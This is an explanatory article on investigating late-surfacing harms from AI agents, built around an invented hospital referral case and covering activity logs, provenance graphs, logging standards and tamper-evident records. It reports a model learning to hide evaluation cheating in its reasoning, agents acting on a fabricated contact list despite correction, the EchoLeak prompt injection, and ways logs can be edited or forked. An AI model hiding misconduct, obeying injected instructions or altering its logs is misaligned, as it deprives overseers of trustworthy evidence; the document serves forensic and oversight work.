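# Tracing late-surfacing harms back to the AI actions that caused them

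## What tracing a late harm involves

Tracing a late-surfacing harm means working out which actions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to an injury or loss that people recognised only weeks, months or years later. It draws on digital forensics (recovering and interpreting evidence from computers), accident investigation as practised in aviation, and the methods medical statisticians use to link an exposure to a disease.

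Much of the recent writing concerns AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, email or booking software. Many agents keep a memory from one task to the next, and organisations chain agents together so that one agent's output becomes another's input. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how a small error early in a run can grow into a severe failure, with harm that is delayed and hard to attribute. The survey is about runs that last minutes, hours or days. When the harm surfaces eight or nine months after the action, the investigator also has to deal with lost records and with everything else that happened in between.

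### Terms

A late-surfacing harm is one that people recognise only weeks, months or years after the AI action that contributed to it. The delay runs from the earliest relevant AI action to the start of an investigation. Part of the investigation is finding out which actions were relevant, so the measured delay can change along the way.

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act, but the legal definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are somewhat wider. A company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name is also a provider. The same article defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other damage, so a case can still meet the definition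 when a chain of other people's decisions lies between the AI system and the patient.

An activity log is the time-ordered record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and tool calls. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that it cover every component of an agent, including the software around the model, along with timestamps and an identifier for the model in use. A provenance record states where a piece of data, a model version or an instruction came from, and what else derives from it. A log can show that an agent wrote a note in February and ranked a patient in March, but showing that the ranking drew on the note requires a provenance record. Without such a record, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, an operator who finds a bad entry in an agent's memory cannot withdraw the later material derived from it.

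### An invented hospital case

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A hospital uses three AI agents to handle referrals. One summarises letters from clinics, another ranks the patients, and the third books appointments.

| Date | Event | Days before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The ranking agent stores a note that letters in one clinic's template are routine | 273 |
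| 3 March | A new version of the summariser begins to drop the word "urgent" from letters in that template | 262 |
| 14 April | The clinic abandons the template, which ends both faults; nobody has noticed either | 220 |
| 20 November | An audit finds an excess of late-stage diagnoses | 0 |

The audit counts 60 late-stage diagnoses among the 2,000 patients referred in the six weeks from 3 March to 14 April. In the same weeks a year earlier there were 40 among 2,000. The rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, an excess of 20 patients, but the hospital cannot tell from the count which 20. If the investigation starts on the day of the audit, the delay from the note is 273 days. The faulty summaries date from 262 to 220 days before the audit.

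The note was the only fault for eleven days, until a second appeared on 3 March and both were present from then on. Either might have been enough to move an urgent patient down the list, or it may have taken both.

Researchers have described each of the mechanisms involved. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for the memory systems of AI agents, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a summary may shorten to "allergic to peanuts", losing the severity that matters for any later decision. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists a slower version, in which repeated summarising gradually removes nuance from what an agent has stored. A hospital can't count on the next agent to catch the loss, either. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent accepts another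 agent's faulty output as valid input. They cite an experiment with a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic) in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

### Three questions that need different evidence

An investigation has to answer three questions: what happened and in what order (reconstruction), which actions or conditions caused the harm (causal attribution), and which person or organisation must answer for it (accountability). *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for investigating multi-agent systems, argues that current practice conflates these questions, although each has its own standard of evidence.

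In the hospital, reconstruction means finding out, for each patient, which version of the summariser handled the letter, what the summary contained, whether the ranking agent retrieved its note, and what date the booking agent gave. Activity logs can supply all of this if they are complete and unaltered.

A perfect reconstruction would still not establish the cause, because it contains only what happened. To show that the missing word delayed a patient, the investigator needs some evidence of what would have happened if the word had been included. One way to get it is replay, which means running the recorded system again with a single element changed. Even a successful replay shows only that the patient would have had an earlier appointment. The investigator would need medical evidence, beyond the three agents' logs, to determine whether that appointment would have caught the disease at an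 earlier stage.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways in which causal attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step still hard to identify. In the third case, there is no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable on their own, so the investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents together. Better record-keeping helps only with the first two. If the hospital's patients lost their places only where the note and the faulty summary coincided, it would be a mistake to single out either one as the cause.

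Accountability requires evidence from outside the AI system, such as contracts, approvals, test reports and complaints. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that a party's responsibility depends both on whether it contributed to the harm and on what it knew or should reasonably have known beforehand. They judge this by what a reasonably informed actor in the same role would have foreseen, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor records. Under their scheme, a party that contributed to a harm it could not have foreseen bears no responsibility. The responsibility left unassigned goes to institutions that had the power to close this gap, for instance through certification or compensation, but did not. In the hospital case, the relevant questions are who approved the new summariser and whether they tested it on letters in that clinic's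 template.

The link from agent to responsible party can break for mundane reasons. Reid and colleagues mention agents that act through a service account shared by several people, so the log identifies the agent but not the person behind it. The evidence is also usually split when more than one organisation is involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attacking agents, while OpenAI separately discovered the anomalous activity in its own evaluation that had produced them.

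Sardianos and colleagues turn these differences into a ladder of four tiers:

- **E0:** a plausible story pieced together from the trace, which can suggest hypotheses and counts as no evidence at all.
- **E1:** a sealed record with proof that it is unaltered and complete, which supports a description of what the system recorded.
- **E2:** the same record plus replay or similar tests, with stated margins of error, which supports a claim of causation.
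- **E3:** all of that plus independent records from other organisations, which supports naming a responsible party.

They expect most real investigations to stop at E1, and they warn that basing an accusation on such evidence leads to confident mistakes. The ladder is part of a design that nobody has yet built in full, so for now it is useful as a check on what an investigator may claim.

Mixing up the questions can also lead to a wrong or incomplete repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes operators who retrain a model when the fault lies in its memory. Similarly, an engineer at the hospital who finds the summariser fault first may repair it and close the case without removing the ranking agent's note.

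### Two kinds of lateness

Some harms happen at once but are discovered late. For example, an intruder might copy patient files in one night, and the hospital might learn of it only six months later. The damage was already complete the next morning, and a better alarm would have detected it then. Sardianos and colleagues have this kind of harm in mind when they say the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, given how long intruders can stay in a system undetected.

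Other harms, described by Hu and colleagues, build up over weeks or months, and no check of single interactions would detect them. For example, small discriminatory signals can compound into unequal outcomes across a population. An earlier alarm would detect less in these cases, because little or no harm is visible on any given day.

The hospital case is one of the slow harms. When a summary drops the word "urgent" from a patient's letter on 3 March, the patient is no sicker that evening than in the morning, but the disease advances during the wait. Some patients receive a late-stage diagnosis in any year, so no single diagnosis looks suspicious, and the excess appears only when someone counts. But anyone who compared the letter with its summary on 3 March could have seen the error that day. Even when a harm is slow, its cause can be found early if someone checks the work as well as the outcomes.

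A harm can also surface late because its cause lies dormant. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on a diabetic patient over several months. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes them in its reply. There is no attacker, and no single memory operation fails, but the notes that made the leak possible are months old. The ranking agent's note similarly had no effect until a letter in the right template arrived.

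### What delay does to a case

**Records expire.** According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company, which develops the Claude models, automatically deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. There are exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and special agreements. Under the zero-retention arrangement described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts and responses after returning the reply. Suppose the hospital's summariser ran on a service with the 30-day rule and the hospital kept no copies. The provider would have deleted the last faulty summary by 14 May, 190 days before the audit. The hospital could have kept its own logs despite the provider's rule, but someone there would have had to decide to do so in advance.

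**Models are replaced.** Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company gave notice on 19 February 2026 that it would retire Claude Haiku 3 on 20 April, 60 days later. The notice period was 62 days for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 114 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three periods are much shorter than the 262 days between the new summariser and the audit. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats a commitment to preserve the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained model, but an outside investigator would still need the company's help to run a retired one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds that a provider may update a model without announcing it, so an investigator could test a different version from the one that caused the harm and have no way of knowing.

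**Memories and document stores change.** An agent's memory grows, staff add and remove documents, and engineers update settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that a copy taken in November shows these only as they were in November. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on coding agents used for months at a time, reports that condensing old sessions discards the detail that connects one decision to another, and that a memory system can stop working without an error message.

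 The failure that *Memory as Infrastructure* treats as most serious is this silent one, because people go on trusting the memory in the meantime.

The records that survive can be misleading. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an agent may store a passing remark and later reuse it as established knowledge. By November the ranking agent's note could look like a plain fact about the template, with no trace of the letters that prompted it. Reid and colleagues describe a real example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and a second created an empty file with a matching name. From then on the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no list. In the experiments of *When Errors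 Become Memories* (2026), an error could also remain as a latent trace in a model's memory after it had vanished from the model's ordinary responses.

**Other causes accumulate.** Between March and November, the hospital might have lost a specialist, changed its scanning equipment or taken on patients from a neighbouring district. Comparing the same weeks in two years removes the effect of the season but little else. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the months when it was nearing collapse. The agent's safety violations increased over time, which looked like an effect of its growing memory. But they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

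To separate the two effects, the researchers tested the same requests on frozen copies of the memory at different lengths and compared each answer with one produced without memory. Violations due to memory rose as the memory grew. Some of the requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates don't measure how often such failures occur in practice, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. The hospital has frozen copies from February or March only if somebody made them at the time.

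### The order of the work

Tracing a late harm involves seven steps, in this order: record, protect, keep, notice, reconstruct, test, correct. The first three belong to forensic readiness, the arrangements an organisation makes before any incident so that a later investigation has usable evidence. In the hospital they had to be in place by 20 February, nine months before anyone had a reason to want them. Sardianos and colleagues say bluntly that no amount of diligence after an incident can make up for evidence that nobody arranged to collect.

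Noticing begins when the audit counts 60 against 40 and someone asks whether the referral agents had anything to do with it. The investigators then reconstruct each letter's path and test whether the note, the summaries or both delayed the patients. Correction comes last. The hospital has to repair the summariser and remove the note, although by November neither seems to be doing anything wrong, because the clinic's change of template has already stopped the damage.

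## Deciding what to record

Suppose the hospital's log for 10 March shows that the ranking agent placed a certain patient in the routine queue. Someone reading the entry in November can tell that the ranking happened and when, but not why. The entry would be the same whether the agent followed its stored note, the summary lacked the word "urgent", or the patient's letter was never urgent.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between what happened in an agent's run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supported the outcome. A tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without being valid evidence for it.

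### The record of one action

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs to know what went into the ranking as well as what came out.

| What to record | For the ranking of 10 March |
|---|---|
| Assembled input | The exact text the model received, in order |
| System prompt | The standing instructions for ranking referrals |
| Retrieved documents | Any guideline or earlier letter the agent looked up, in the version it found |
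| Memory read and written | The note of 20 February, and anything the agent stored afterwards |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model produced on the way to its answer |
| Tool calls and responses | The request to the queue database, and the reply |
| Model and configuration version | The version that actually answered, and the settings of the software around it |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and seed, which govern randomness in the output |
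| Time | The start and end of each step, with the time zone |
| Identity and authority | Which agent acted, for whom, and with what permission |

The hospital needs to record the assembled input even if it stores every component separately, because the software around a model builds the text that the model receives and may shorten or omit material. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not observe all the error messages in the terminal. The terminal's log would contain every message, but an investigator would need the assembled input to see which ones never reached the model. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, includes a separate manifest of how each context was assembled.

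Memory needs a version history. If the ranking agent had reworded its note in April and the store overwrote the old text, an investigator in November would find only the April wording.

A model's name can also fail to identify the version that ran. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft vocabulary for logging calls to AI models, has separate fields for the model a customer requests and the model that replies, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. The hospital may have requested the summariser under the same name on 2 and 3 March and received different versions. According to the same document, reusing a recorded seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The hospital therefore has to store each summary, since it may not be able to generate it again.

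Ezell and colleagues also ask for details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. The booking agent's tool is the appointment calendar. If the patient received a date in June, the investigator needs to know whether any earlier slots were free on 10 March. If there were none, an urgent ranking might not have helped.

Sardianos and colleagues name five points at which to collect all this: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. They say an agent can't bypass these points without failing to act.

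### Matching evidence to causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups, and link each to the information that would test it.

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the software around the model).
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails, or poor information.
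- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes behaviour and makes no claim that the agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but the other two cause them. An investigator who concludes that the summariser "overlooked" a word has described the error but still has to find out why the new version made it.

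When three agents work in sequence, one fault can also belong to several groups. The summariser's new version is a system factor, and dropping the word is an error of observation. For the ranking agent, which receives the finished summary, the missing word is a contextual factor. The investigators therefore have to apply the framework to each agent separately.

Investigators can test for system factors using system documentation, change logs and the scaffolding's logs. They can test for contextual factors using user prompts, outside information and details of the tools. For cognitive errors, they can use the model's responses and actions, its reasoning traces, the log's metadata, and whatever allows them to run the system again. This evidence is weaker because all of it also bears on system and contextual factors.

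Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories described what happened, but nobody could tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Telling the two apart would require the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces, none of which outsiders had.

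Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who request it.

| | In every incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
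| System | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and harmless settings such as the seed | Training and evaluation documents, and a change log for each new version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, and what access it requires | Each attempted call, what the tool returned, its state, and any errors |

For serious incidents they add secure access to the system itself, with the same model version and software as at the time.

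A change log can help even the developer find the cause of a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company tentatively explained that several changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may have caused the problem in combination. An outsider without a list of those changes could not have formed that hypothesis.

When a harm surfaces late, investigators have to rely on the retained material instead of a report made at the time. Nobody at the hospital files a report on 10 March, because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

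### Linking the records into a graph

Even with a complete set of records, an investigator still has to work out which items belong together. A provenance graph stores those connections. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV-DM, a general vocabulary for such graphs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the most mature standard vocabulary for causal history and shows how it fits AI agents.

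PROV-DM has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a letter or a summary. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as summarising. An agent is anything that bears responsibility for an activity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect the nodes and point backwards, from a result to its source.

For the patient of 10 March the graph would contain these links:

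- **Note.** On 20 February the activity of writing the note *used* several letters from one clinic. The note *wasGeneratedBy* that activity and *wasDerivedFrom* those letters.
- **Summary.** On 10 March the activity of summarising *used* the patient's letter and *wasAssociatedWith* the summariser in its new version. The summary *wasGeneratedBy* the activity and *wasDerivedFrom* the letter.
- **Ranking.** The activity of ranking *used* both the summary and the note. The patient's priority *wasGeneratedBy* it.
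- **Booking.** The activity of booking *used* the priority and the calendar. The appointment *wasGeneratedBy* it.
- **Responsibility.** The summariser, the ranking agent and the booking agent each *actedOnBehalfOf* the hospital's referrals office.

The investigator starts at the appointment and follows the links back through the booking and the priority to the ranking. From there, one branch leads through the summary to the patient's letter, and the other leads through the note to the February letters.

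Following the links forward from the note identifies every patient whose ranking used it. This list would narrow the search for the 20 excess diagnoses, but it would also include patients who were not harmed.

The links alone would not reveal the missing word. Derivation, as Wang and colleagues define it, establishes where content came from but not whether the change was correct, so a bad summary has the same *wasDerivedFrom* link to its letter as a good one. Someone has to read both texts to find the fault, so the hospital must keep the contents as well as the graph.

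A *used* link shows that a step received an input, not that the input influenced the result. Wang and colleagues distinguish links by their origin. The software that runs the agent records *instrumented* links as the agent works, including *used* and *wasGeneratedBy*. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards. Any claim that a decision depended on a particular input is an inferred link, and testing it takes replay or a similar experiment. *Declared* links, such as a citation that the agent writes into its own answer, are the weakest. In the hospital's graph, the link from the ranking to the note is instrumented. It establishes that the note was part of the input, but any claim that the note moved the patient down the queue is still an inference.

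Several designs build on the W3C vocabulary. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend it to prompts, responses and decisions, which earlier methods did not connect to the rest of a workflow. They evaluated their open-source system across small local devices, cloud services and high-performance computers. *Agent libOS* uses a graph whose links record structure but not why the model acted as it did. It also checks each graph for missing required items. Such a check in March would have warned the hospital of a gap while there was still time to fill it.

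### When everything is a possible cause

The hospital's graph is easy to read because it contains one patient. Investigators of ordinary computers have long had trouble with dependency explosion. A long-running program reads many inputs and writes many outputs, and in the record every output appears to depend on every earlier input. Sardianos and colleagues consider the problem more severe for language models, because every token (a word or piece of a word) in a shared context could be a cause of every later action.

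Suppose the ranking agent handles 50 patients in one session. Its context holds 50 summaries, ten stored notes and one system prompt. Each of these 61 items is 200 tokens long, so the context holds 12,200 tokens. With 50 rankings, there are 610,000 possible links between a token and a ranking.

Sardianos and colleagues reduce the number of possible links by dividing the context by source. Software outside the agent's control labels each stretch of text with its origin as it enters the context, and the label can't change afterwards. Each summary, note or prompt then counts as one unit, which leaves 61 × 50 = 3,050 possible links. The 2,000 patients from the six weeks would fill 40 such sessions, for a total of 122,000 possible links. The labels help the investigator but do little to protect the agent, because text marked as untrusted still measurably influences models.

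To narrow down the remaining segments, Sardianos and colleagues compare each one's wording and meaning with the action. Where they have access to the model's internals, they also measure how strongly the segment bore on the output. They use both methods only to choose which segments to test. The evidence comes from removing a segment and running the system again.

Such shortcuts could mislead the hospital. Comparing wording would match the patient's ranking to the patient's own summary and probably discard the other 49 summaries, but a place in a queue also depends on who else is in it. If the summariser dropped "urgent" when summarising some letters and not others, the patients whose summaries kept the word moved ahead.

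Large graphs also take a lot of space to store and time to search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for low-risk ones. This may fail for late harms, because someone has to judge the risk before anyone knows about the harm. On 20 February, for example, a note about one clinic's letter template would have looked routine.

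### What a reasoning trace can show

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This trace looks like the most direct evidence of why an agent acted, and sometimes it is informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping unit tests.

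The same study found that when the researchers applied strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought, for example by penalising models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide the undesirable behaviour. How far an investigator can rely on a trace therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. If the model was trained in this way, a trace that shows no misconduct is poor evidence that none occurred. Ezell and colleagues also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, even without such pressure.

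Researchers disagree about what to do with reasoning traces. Ezell and colleagues list them among the evidence for all three groups of causes. Wang and colleagues accept a link taken from a trace if the investigator reports it as declared and then checks it by other means, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Sardianos and colleagues are stricter, keeping the trace as an object that itself needs explaining and allowing it no causal links. The last two positions, both from 2026, come from a survey and a design and rest on earlier experiments.

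For the hospital, the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose the ranking agent's trace for 10 March reads "no urgency mentioned, routine queue". The investigator then has good reason to compare the summary with the letter, which will settle whether the word is missing. The trace doesn't mention the note, but the investigator can't rule out a cause just because a trace omits it.

### Identifying agents and connecting organisations

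*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers and activity logs, in an early attempt to make the use of agents visible to people outside the organisation running them. Chan and Ezell developed the work on logs further in the 2025 framework. Identifiers have made less progress. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorisation back to the human who originally gave it.

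A name like "ranking agent" is too vague for an investigation. The record should distinguish the product, the copy the hospital configured, the particular session, and the person or office on whose behalf it ran. In PROV-DM, a chain of *actedOnBehalfOf* links can express this delegation, from a subordinate agent to the agent that coordinates it and then to a person.

The record should show who gave an agent permission to act, and when, as well as which agent acted. The hospital may be able to prove that the ranking agent wrote the note on 20 February and still not know who allowed it to store rules that would govern later sessions.

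Two organisations can connect their logs if both record the same identifier. Under a W3C standard called Trace Context, the calling system sends an identifier with its request, and the receiving system records it in its own log. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, explains that the draft conventions carry this identifier across the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools.

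A simpler link is the identifier that a provider attaches to each response. If the hospital stores it with the summary, the provider can use it to look for its own record of the same call. Ezell and colleagues describe how OpenAI's feedback process uses such a link. A user who reports a problem can include the conversation's identifier, which the company uses to find the logs. Neither kind of link helps if one side has already deleted its records.

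The fields that name the other party can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other providers' models.

Some organisations send all their model traffic through one gateway and log it there. Boyu Wang cautions that a gateway records only what passes through it, and that local planning, retrieval and tool use need their own logging. A gateway's log would not show the ranking agent's search of its own memory, but it would include the text of the note as part of the model's input if the hospital had chosen to log content.

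### Logging standards

OpenTelemetry, the most widely discussed technical vocabulary, does not make that choice by default. It is an open-source project that provides common formats for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, which has a start and an end. For a call to a generative model, it requires only two fields in every case: the type of operation and the provider's name. It requires others under certain conditions, such as the requested model if it is available. It only recommends recording the temperature, the model version that replied and the response identifier.

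Recording the full input, the output and the system instructions is opt-in, since they may contain sensitive information. Tool definitions are also opt-in, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default because of their size. A hospital that followed the conventions and left content capture off could tell in November that the summariser had handled a call on 10 March, which version ran and how many tokens it produced, but it would not have the letter or the summary.

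The vocabulary is also unfinished. These conventions and the companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, have the status "Development". According to Boyu Wang, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing tools are supposed to keep using their older version by default, so logs from two organisations, or from one organisation before and after an upgrade, may follow different versions.

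ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard for AI system logging (numbered 24970), uses risk to determine which events to log. It describes a log entry as typically holding a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. Under the draft, logging must make it possible to connect events with one another, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

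The draft lists possible triggers for a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, drift in the model's behaviour, and user requests with their outcomes. The software would not detect one missing word in a fluent summary as an error, and the letters were not unusual inputs. The hospital would have a record of the summary only if it logged ordinary requests and outcomes.

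Another provision requires the technical documentation to explain and justify how the organisation chose which events to log. With that explanation, the hospital's investigators in November could tell whether an absent record had gone missing or nobody had planned to make it.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European draft numbered prEN 18229-1, builds on the international text and ties it to the AI Act. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system from changes in its users or surroundings. The clinic's switch to another template on 14 April was a change in the surroundings, and recording it would explain why the faults stopped. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was complete, with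 the international one in its final draft and the European one out for comment.

According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft accordingly has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. If the hospital had reviewed its logging choices in April, it could have started recording how the ranking agent's notes came about, but it would still have had no record of the February note's origin.

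## Keeping the records trustworthy

By November the hospital's log for 10 March is 255 days old. The software around the ranking agent wrote it, and hospital staff run the computer that stores it. The investigation could reflect badly on both the software's supplier and the hospital, and either may have had the chance to change the log since. Sardianos and colleagues describe this problem as "the record is produced by the suspects" and build their design around it.

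To rely on the log, an investigator needs it to have three properties:

- **Integrity:** the entries present are the ones originally written. Someone who inserts the word "urgent" into a stored summary in October destroys it.
- **Completeness:** no entry is missing. The log is incomplete if the ranking agent stored two notes on 20 February and only one appears.
- **Truth:** each entry matches what happened. An entry that names the old summariser is false if the new one wrote the summary, even if nobody has touched the entry since.

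Signatures and hash chains, the usual protection, deal only with integrity.

### Editing one entry in a chain

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

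| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 February: the ranking agent stores its note | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10 March: the summary, without "urgent" | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 10 March: the patient goes into the routine queue | b409 | 52fa |

Suppose someone adds "urgent" to entry 2 in October, which would shift suspicion from the summariser to the ranking agent. The entry now hashes to e83d, which doesn't match the stored b409. The editor can overwrite b409 with e83d, but entry 3 still contains b409. If the editor replaces that too, entry 3's fingerprint changes from 52fa to 19c6. The chain is then consistent, and nobody can find the edit by examining the log alone, but anyone who copied down 52fa in March can detect it by comparing the two fingerprints.

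The log is therefore tamper-evident only if somebody keeps a fingerprint where the editor can't reach it. A fingerprint held this way is a commitment, meaning that the hospital can later produce the record and show that it is unaltered, but can't substitute another. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, makes the latest fingerprint available so that the operator can store it on an outside medium that can't be overwritten.

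In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what a chain detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Each entry in their chain stores only the fingerprint of the entry before it. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Comparing the log with commitments on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

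*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes an older scheme that protects past entries from an intruder who takes over the logging computer. The logging computer starts with a secret key that a second, trusted computer also holds. After sealing each entry with the current key, the logging computer replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in during June finds only the current key and can't work back to the keys used in March. The trusted computer can derive every key from the first and check the whole log.

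Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the computer writes. They add that cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion takes a medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The scheme also depends on the computer having followed the procedure when it wrote the March entries, so it wouldn't help against a hospital that had kept a copy of the first key.

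### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one entry in a simple chain, an investigator needs the entries around it, which here belong to other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains, called the root.

*RFC 9162*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth is in the tree, the log's operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three fingerprints: that of the third entry, the joint one of the first two, and the joint one of the last three. The checker hashes the fourth entry, combines it with each of these in turn, and compares the result with the root. If the hospital logged three steps for each of its 2,000 patients, the tree would have 6,000 entries, and an inclusion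 proof would need at most 13 fingerprints, or 416 bytes with SHA-256. The investigator would not see any other patient's letter.

A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having new entries added at the end. In the same example, suppose the operator published a root when the log had four entries. To show that those four are unchanged in the seven-entry log, the operator needs to supply only the joint fingerprint of the last three, which combines with the old root to give the new root.

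The specification is for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Anyone can watch these logs, so a website's owner can find a certificate that nobody there requested. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, describes Certificate Transparency as deploying append-only Merkle logs at internet scale, continuing work that began with Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps for documents.

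A public log still requires some trust. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different clients, so a fork is still possible. An operator can instead put its roots on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. They consider write-once storage enough for internal audits.

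When a harm surfaces late, the date of the commitment matters as much as the technology. A root published on 10 March would show that the day's entries are the original ones, but if it were first published in November, it would show only that nobody had changed them since then.

### Events that never reached the log

Suppose the ranking agent stored two notes on 20 February but logged only one, while an agent at another hospital stored one note and logged it. The two logs can be identical, with the same fingerprints and valid signatures, so no test of the logs alone can reveal which one is missing a note. Zhao (2026) uses this argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to prove that signatures, hash chains and even outside copies of the fingerprints can't establish that a log is complete.

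The proof assumes that the party under audit can omit actions but doesn't invent them. Under that assumption, refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. For example, one authentic summary without the word "urgent" refutes the claim that the summariser always kept that word. To support the claim, the hospital would need evidence from outside the summariser's log that no summary is missing.

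Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own record, shows four from the same account. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log lost the entry, or a person used the account. The hospital could likewise compare letters received with summaries logged. If its mail system counted 2,000 letters and the log held 1,994 summaries, the hospital would need to account for the other six letters.

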